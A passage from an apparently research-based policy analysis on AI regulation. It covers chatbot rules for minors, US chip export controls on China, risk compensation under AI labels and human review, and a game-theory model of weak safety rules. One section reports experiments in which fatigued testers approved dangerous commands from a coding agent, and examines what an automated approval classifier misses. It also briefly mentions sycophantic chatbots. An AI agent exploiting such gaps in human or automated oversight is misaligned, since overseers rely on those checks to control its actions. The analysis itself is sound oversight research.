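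Such rules reduce the privacy risk without removing it. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that there is "no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive". An age check can also link a real name to conversations that the user thought were anonymous, and those conversations may later be sold. Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a personal blog, reports that one prospective buyer has bid $10 million for assets that include the app and its users' stored chats. Nobody has measured how much personal data age checks on chatbots have exposed.

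### A full ban or a narrower cut?

A legislator could leave teenagers their chatbots and interrupt one step of the mechanism instead.

| Intervention | Step it interrupts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban for minors | All conversation with companions | Move to other apps, sudden loss of support, age checks for adults |
| Time limit | Very long daily use | A crisis within the permitted time |
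| Changed model behaviour | Attachment to the chatbot | Less comfort, move to unrestricted apps |
| Crisis referral | Failure to respond to a suicidal user | Continued dependence, referrals that users ignore |
| Parental controls and alerts | Crises that no adult notices | Parents who never set them up, alerts that fail |

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, takes the narrower approach. It requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* describes the protections as moderate. An important advantage of the crisis procedure over a ban is that it protects users whose age the company has got wrong. A chatbot following such a procedure would have had 55 occasions to direct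 Juliana Peralta to help.

New York has gone further with a law signed in October 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027. Chatbots may not present themselves to minors as human, as having feelings, or as a friend, partner or mentor. They also may not ask unprompted emotional questions or bring up a child's health or personal details from past chats. Companies must apply these restrictions to anyone they haven't confirmed as an adult. They must offer at least one age check that doesn't rely solely on government ID, and must delete the data after use, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

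The New York law should make attachment less likely while leaving homework help available. However, Tech:NYC, an industry group, called its wording "vague" in The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, and the law forbids a chatbot to present anything to a minor as a personal opinion. Its limits on memory could also create a new risk, because a chatbot that retains nothing about a child's emotional health may treat the fifty-fifth mention of suicide as the first. This is only a hypothesis, and a good referral on every mention would largely solve the problem.

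Parental controls appeal to people who oppose bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends them, along with transparency and targeted safeguards, and considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective approaches copied from social media. But in a test of ChatGPT that Brinsa mentions, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that parents shouldn't rely on the alerts alone.

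The choice between a ban and narrower measures depends heavily on displacement. Let m be the share of banned teenagers who move to another app, k the risk there relative to the original app, and c the share of the original risk that narrower measures would remove. If those who give up chatbots face no further risk, a ban does better only when

m × k < 1 − c

Suppose that crisis referral and changed behaviour would halve the risk. A ban would then reduce risk more if fewer than half of the teenagers moved to other apps that were as dangerous as the original, or fewer than a quarter if those apps were twice as dangerous. If most of them moved to a general assistant with a reliable crisis response, it could be much less dangerous than the original, and displacement would then work in the ban's favour.

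Nobody has measured m, k or c for any of these interventions. Until someone does, crisis referral has the strongest case for coming first, because it addresses the best documented failure, doesn't take away anyone's companion and doesn't require proof of age. A ban on companion chatbots for minors could also be right, particularly for children who have never used one and so wouldn't suddenly lose it.

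## What did restrictions on advanced chips change?

Export controls on chips act near the start of a risk mechanism, before anyone has trained a model, and so much earlier than a ban on companion chatbots, which comes between a finished product and its users. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. Chinese companies have since rented computing power abroad, obtained smuggled machines and bought more domestic chips, so the effect of the controls depends on how much computing power these routes supply.

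### The mechanism and the routes around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the controls, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". BIS fears that a Chinese developer could obtain many advanced chips and train a powerful model on them. China's armed forces or intelligence services could then use that model, or the chips themselves, against the United States and its allies.

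Chips look like a good place to break this chain because a few firms control the supply. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and chipmakers need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce them at scale. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can seize them, which they can't do with a downloaded model. The drawback is that restricting chips is blunt, as Curl and Rozenshtein find upstream measures generally are.

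This bluntness also matters for the military aim, because a government that is short of chips can decide who gets them. Suppose, with invented figures, that China's armed forces need 2% of the country's AI chips and that the controls halve the total. The armed forces then need 4% of what remains, and the government can still meet that need in full, leaving civilian companies to bear the whole shortage. The controls therefore work best against military projects that need a large share of the country's computing power or depend on models from civilian companies.

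On a fault tree, computing power sits under an AND gate because nobody can train a large model without it. Below it is an OR gate, because any of several routes can be enough. A Chinese company can buy chips legally, get smuggled ones, rent them in another country or use Chinese ones. It can also find ways to train with fewer chips. US officials have tried to block these routes one after another, but have twice allowed legal sales again.

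### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | US tightens both sets of controls |
| December 2024 | US adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; China bans exports of three minerals to the US |
| January to May 2025 | US issues a worldwide licensing system, then announces that it won't enforce it |
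| April to July 2025 | US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees to grant them |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | US allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips abroad; Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

The 2022 rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the means of making them. BIS updated the rule a year later, partly through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the next major step extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

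Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the 2023 limits. The H200 is much more powerful, though two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling the H200 to China. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

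The Chinese government then held back most of the H200s. US officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would have been about a sixth of the number held in Hong Kong.

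On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling licensed AI chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. The US government has never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

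The latest rule, in force since 19 November, concerns chips that never enter China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

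The threshold counts data centres together only if they operate as one linked system. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. That would be enough to answer users' questions, since each question can go to a different site, but it would be of little use for a single large training run, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder training more than everyday use. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

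### How short of computing power are Chinese companies?

The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology companies get a fifth of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, and that this share could rise to a third in 2027. He calls the estimates credible but doesn't name their source. If they are right, capacity abroad would rise from a quarter of domestic capacity to half. Losing all of it would remove a fifth of the companies' computing power today, but a third of what they planned to have in 2027.

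Some of this renting would happen even without the restrictions. ByteDance has many TikTok users in Southeast Asia, and it makes sense to run the app's AI features near them. But ByteDance and Alibaba have also reportedly trained models overseas. Training doesn't need to be near users, so the overseas training is easier to explain if the companies could not get enough suitable chips at home.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His remark deserves some weight because a company's president has reason to reassure investors, although a company also has some reason to exaggerate the damage from a rule it dislikes. The remark is evidence of a setback for commercial AI, but it doesn't show whether the armed forces are short of chips.

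The lag between Chinese and American models is closer to what the controls are supposed to change. Analysts measure such a lag as the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed for any given score by a factor of g each year, and that a follower has 1/r of the leader's computing power. If both know the same methods, the follower matches the leader's score after

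log r / log g years

If g is 3, a follower with a third of the leader's computing power is one year behind, and a follower with a ninth is two years behind. A large shortage of chips may therefore cause only a modest lag, which a follower can shorten further by learning from the leader's models. A six-month lag also represents twice as much progress when AI improves twice as fast.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is different from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but a Chinese company can keep its best model private, and an American company can publish its model's parameters. The open-weight lag matters more for assessing filters on guarded models than for assessing chip controls.

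### Renting and smuggling

Renting chips abroad was a legal form of displacement for most of this period. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls generally covered chips sent to China or to Chinese-owned companies, but Chinese companies could still use chips owned by others in a third country. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan. Some analysts saw an advantage in this because it made Chinese companies dependent on computing power that the United States could later cut off. Miller points out that the Trump administration did little to develop that leverage.

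Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. A smuggler can pose as an honest customer at each sale. Huang blamed this "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

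His admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much. The amount matters because a thousand smuggled H200s would only slightly exceed what a Chinese company can still rent at one data centre under the new threshold, while a hundred thousand would match the largest allowance that US officials are understood to have given any one Chinese buyer.

Technical evidence from the models has a similar limit. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. No Chinese company could legally import Blackwells, but the patterns don't prove smuggling because they don't show where the chips were. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot most likely trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.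 Training on Blackwells rented there would leave the same patterns as training on Blackwells smuggled into China.

### Chinese chips and cheaper training

James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. But Miller expects Huawei, China's best hope for advanced chips, to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Both can be true, because Chinese companies can dominate a market Nvidia can barely enter even if they supply far less than their customers want.

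How much of the lost supply Huawei replaces depends on how much Chinese companies would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei's 4% makes up a fifth of the loss if they would have taken 20% of Nvidia's output, and half if they would have taken 8%. Other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that still get through make up more of it.

The two main parts of the US policy also have opposing effects on Huawei. Restrictions on chips push customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. A government could keep the restrictions on machines and drop most of those on chips, and the H200 policy was a step in that direction. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, argued in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

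Chinese developers have also learned to get more from the chips they have. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. The controls clearly influenced this solution. But computing power is expensive for everybody, so American companies also look for savings, and they can use any method DeepSeek publishes on many more chips. Better methods help China catch up only to the extent that its rivals don't adopt them.

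### Minerals and lost sales

China's clearest retaliation came in December 2024, when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the Biden administration's growing chip controls and puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a substitution, because Americans face less risk from Chinese AI but a new risk of shortages in their factories.

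China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. After the US rule of November 2026, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The analyst Bonnie Glaser told Voice of America that exporters still need licences and that the ban on supplying the US military remains in force (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Not all of China's mineral controls were responses to the chip restrictions. Its April 2025 restrictions on seven rare earth elements followed Trump's tariffs, which he could have imposed without any chip controls.

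Lost sales are a cost rather than a countervailing risk, unless they weaken American companies so much that China catches up. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. Her reply is plausible as long as other customers are waiting to buy the same chips, but the Chinese market will be harder to replace if demand for AI falls.

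### What would have happened without the controls?

The chip controls affected every large Chinese developer at once, so there is no similar group that could still buy any chip it wanted after 2022. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, economists could compare Italian programmers with French ones to measure the effect. For the chip controls, the best available method is to check whether each development had another cause.

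| Development | Reason to expect it anyway | What the controls probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chips | Government subsidies that began long before 2022 | Customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips |
| More efficient training | High price of computing power | Methods suited to the permitted chips |
| Renting abroad | Users in other countries | A reason to train models there |
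| Smuggling | Avoiding taxes, perhaps | Almost all of it |
| The 2024 minerals ban | Wider trade disputes | The occasion for it, and probably the timing |

The H200 episode, in which the United States lifted a restriction, is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, because their own government stopped most of the deliveries. By 2026, American rules were no longer the only obstacle to sales. Chinese officials may have wanted self-sufficiency all along and would have limited Nvidia's sales eventually. Or four years of controls may have taught them that the United States could cut off any chip they came to rely on. The controls are much more to blame for the loss of the Chinese market if the second explanation is right.

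### The best case that they worked

Supporters of the controls can point to the trouble Chinese companies take to get around them. The companies train models in other countries, and smuggling machines into China is profitable. Companies with enough good chips would have no reason to pay for this. Chinese factories can't make up the shortage soon because they lack the best chipmaking equipment. Miller considers privileged access to chips an important reason American companies lead in AI, and he expects the November rule to put Chinese developers further behind.

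This case is weakest on military effects. The evidence shows that Tencent and Alibaba have less computing power than they want, but not that the Chinese armed forces have less capable AI than they would otherwise have. The American lead also has other causes, including an early start and heavy private investment. A supporter could reply that military AI increasingly depends on civilian models, so a setback for Alibaba eventually sets back the army too. This is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese government can easily check it.

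### The best case that they backfired

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang arguing on an April podcast that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese developers who might have built on Nvidia's chips now have to get Huawei's to work. Their money pays for Huawei's next generation of chips, their engineers find and fix the faults, and the United States loses a source of influence. China has also shown that it can retaliate by restricting minerals that American factories need. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

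The argument that the controls backfire is weakest on production. Developers can't switch to chips that Huawei is unable to make, and a company with 4% of Nvidia's output is not yet much of a rival. It is also unclear whether open sales would have kept China dependent, given that its government left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. The backfire argument is therefore mostly a prediction about the 2030s, while the case for the controls rests on a shortage today. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years will care more about the shortage, while someone who expects a long competition will worry more about Huawei.

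The November rule may provide better evidence than the first four years of restrictions did, because Chinese companies differ in how much computing power they rent abroad. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If enforcement is strict, researchers can compare the later models of companies that rented heavily with the later models of companies that rented little.

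## Do people become less careful when a safeguard is present?

People can take less care when a safeguard makes them feel better protected. This is called risk compensation, and most of the research on it concerns driving. AI raises two similar worries. Labels on synthetic images may lead viewers to trust images that have no label, and a person who checks an AI system's decisions may stop looking for errors once the system has been right many times.

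### Seat belts and reckless driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without seat belts and other compulsory devices. Peltzman accepted that the devices made crashes less deadly, but argued that protected drivers drove more recklessly and crashed more often, which cancelled out the benefit. His figures also suggested that some of the danger had moved from people in cars to pedestrians, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer.

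Other economists found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no evidence of the effect. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, again found a sizeable effect, but their estimates were imprecise. On the whole, later research suggests that riskier driving usually removes less than half of the devices' direct benefit.

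In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how much people respond.

It is hard to tell from road statistics how much less careful drivers become when they have a safeguard. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but they used totals for whole countries, states or cities, which don't show how any individual driver changed. Researchers can observe individuals more directly in other settings. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation was "at best partial".

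Peltzman's explanation is that a safety rule does not remove people's reasons for taking risks. A driver still wants to arrive sooner. In the same way, a reader still wants to get through the news quickly, and an employee who reviews a machine's decisions still has many to finish.

### Why a missing warning can mislead

Warnings on false news stories can also make people less careful about stories without warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They ran two online experiments with 6,739 US residents, according to MIT News.

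Readers who trust a headline more because it has no warning are partly right. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put a warning on 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 30 are false, or 37.5%, so readers should trust those 80 a little more than before. But readers then also trust the 30 false ones more, and they trust them far more if they assume that fact-checkers examined every headline. Fact-checkers can't examine them all, because inventing a story is much easier than debunking it.

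Telling readers that many stories remain unchecked may not remove the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Pennycook and colleagues found that marking true stories as "Verified" worked better, since readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. This still requires someone to check the stories.

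### What AI labels did to people's beliefs

A synthetic image typically misleads people in three steps: someone generates a realistic picture, they post it with a false claim, and viewers who can't tell it is synthetic believe the claim. A label is meant to interrupt the last step, but it describes only where the picture came from. That doesn't establish whether the claim is true, because people also illustrate true stories with AI-generated images and post real photographs with false claims.

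Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels on all four combinations. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, who judged whether each post's claim was true. One group saw no labels. Another saw a label on every AI-generated image. For the last group, one in three posts was wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

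Labels raised the chance that participants recognised a false claim with an AI image from 82.1% to 84.9%, so they protected about one in six of those who would otherwise have believed the claim. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. The table's figures for these two side effects are rough estimates for a typical post, calculated from the study's published coefficients.

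| Post | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | Down about 5 percentage points |
| False claim, real photograph | Down about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, real photograph | No significant change |

On these figures, labels reduce the total number of mistakes only if false claims with AI images outnumber false claims with real photographs. That margin must be larger if true stories often have AI illustrations too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that cropped and out-of-context photographs are still a pressing problem.

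The experiment may exaggerate the side effects. Half of its AI images accompanied true claims, so the label didn't indicate whether a claim was true, and anyone who treated it as a warning was bound to make mistakes. Realistic AI images in news posts on a real social network may accompany false claims more often, which would make the label a better guide. The spillover onto unlabelled posts is also uncertain, since an earlier experiment on AI labels for headlines found none.

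Other studies measured the benefit but could not detect both side effects. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect, and reduced people's willingness to share the posts by somewhat less. All its images were AI-generated and misleading, so it could not show how labeling affects belief in true claims or real photographs.

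For text, the results are weaker and less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article in a representative British sample but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling them that an AI model had written it made no significant difference to that shift, even though 92% of those who saw an authorship label believed it.

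Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour had a similarly limited effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flatters its users, including one warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. Among 2,610 participants, the banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

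### What EU law now requires

Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their generators produce. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Professional users must visibly label deepfakes, and must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026).

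Poland's digital ministry has stressed that the law does not require a visible label on everything people make with AI, according to *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026). If a file has a hidden mark but no visible label, viewers benefit only when a platform or detection tool reads the mark and tells them.

The implied truth effect could also occur under the law. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, and determined liars will ignore the requirement. Metadata, a common hidden mark, disappears when someone takes a screenshot. Many of the worst fakes will therefore circulate without labels while honest publishers label their pictures, and viewers may find those fakes more believable than before.

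Supporters of labels can reply that people have a right to know when a picture is synthetic, however labels affect their judgement of the news. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, over three quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real social networks. The researchers recommend keeping labels as one measure among several and finding ways to certify authentic pictures. YouTube already certifies some videos with a "Captured with a camera" notice, though such a notice can't show that the caption is true.

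### When a person checks the machine

Article 50's exemption for reviewed text relies on another common safeguard, a person who checks what an AI system produces. If a system misjudges a tissue sample or a prisoner's likelihood of reoffending and nobody notices, a doctor or parole board may act on the mistake. The reviewer is supposed to catch the error before that happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can make a reviewer follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

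Experts make this mistake too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, and could revise their first estimates after seeing an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the AI system's 67 times. This corrected 29 errors but made 38 correct judgements wrong, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. A more accurate system could have done more good than harm. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

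The 38 reversals are about 7% of all assessments. This figure understates how often the experts gave in to bad advice, because the total includes cases where the advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0% for wrong advice in its two samples, one from the US Military Academy and one from the general public.

Some laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had good reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks close to their real work.

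### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, need far more approvals than a pathologist gives in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

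Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

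Fatigue appears to explain part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose in a test environment, so engineers might be more careful with their own company's systems. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline.

Tired testers also added little to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The two safeguards tended to miss the same commands, which is the kind of joint failure that Dung and Mai warn about.

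Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most approval requests, the default for many users. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so independent replication would be valuable.

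Auto mode could encourage risk compensation, because people who trust it leave agents running for longer. If the two rates applied to all sessions of equal length, users would have to run about 2.6 times as many sessions to cancel out the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If their use of the agent rose by about the same proportion, most of the benefit remains, as it did with seat belts.

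### False security and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the promise of human review gives governments a false sense of security and helps them justify using faulty systems.

Human review could increase errors if it leads an organization to accept a less accurate AI system. In an invented example, a welfare office would use a system without review only if it made mistakes in no more than 2% of cases, but it accepts one with a 5% error rate because a person will check every decision. If the reviewers catch 14% of the mistakes, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, 4.3% of the decisions are still wrong, more than double the rate the office would have accepted without review. The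 reviewers would have to catch 60% of the mistakes to bring the rate back to 2%. Whether real agencies lower their standards this much is an open question.

Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of review works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt a system. The EU's AI Act instead requires that review be possible. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that legislators postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

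A reviewer can also be blamed for the errors of a system she could not realistically control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a caseworker has two minutes for each file and her manager counts how many she closes, she has little chance to find an error, but her signature is on the decision. The company that built the system and the agency that bought it then have less reason to fix it.

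Supporters of human review can fairly argue that somebody must be able to stop a bad decision, and that even an imperfect reviewer may notice facts the system never received. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, if that person has the time and authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system carry no career penalty, and that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

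### Designs that improve review

One promising design is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. The medical experts did this and mostly kept their correct judgements, while Anthropic's testers only had to approve or refuse. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but someone who has already reached an answer will at least notice if the machine's answer differs.

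Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may also help them stay careful. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, which is more realistic when a classifier handles routine changes.

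Making corrections easy is a simple improvement, since people in the experiment with 2,784 participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took more effort. Giving people extra information is a less reliable way to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging an AI system they know is usually right.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally insert a harmless but obvious error among the real cases, stop the error from taking effect, and count how many reviewers catch it. Reviewers who know about these tests also have a reason to keep looking.

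## Can a safety rule make AI products less safe?

A company may spend less on safety when it knows the law will make another company spend more, much as a reviewer who trusts a machine may check its work less carefully. This matters because many AI products pass through at least two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions in a hospital.

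*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to argue that a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than no rule at all. This matters because the specialist seems the natural one to regulate, since it knows how the product will be used and deals with the public.

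### Two companies and one product

In the simplest version of the model, the developer first raises the product's safety from zero to a level s₀. The specialist then raises it to s₁, the level the public gets. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue in a fixed proportion. Each company pays for its own safety work, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

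Suppose that the product earns 1 for every unit of safety, that the companies split this equally, and that each company's cost is the square of its effort. Their profits are then:

Developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

Specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without a rule, each company keeps improving the product until a little more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at an effort of 0.25. The finished product has a safety of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

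Now suppose a regulator bars the specialist from selling any product with safety below 0.4. The rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist must supply the whole 0.4 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The developer then collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, and pays nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it makes when it invests in safety, so it stops investing.

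The developer couldn't have profited from this without the rule. The specialist would have added only 0.25 to an untouched model, so the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. The rule guarantees that somebody else will make up most of what the developer leaves out, which Laufer and colleagues call free-riding.

### Which minimums backfire?

A developer that does nothing earns half the minimum, so it prefers to do nothing once the minimum exceeds 0.375. Below that level the rule changes nothing, between 0.375 and 0.5 it lowers safety, and above 0.5 it raises safety because the product must be safer than it was before the rule. The specialist can then no longer do all the work without a loss, so the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business.

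| Minimum required | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Product safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
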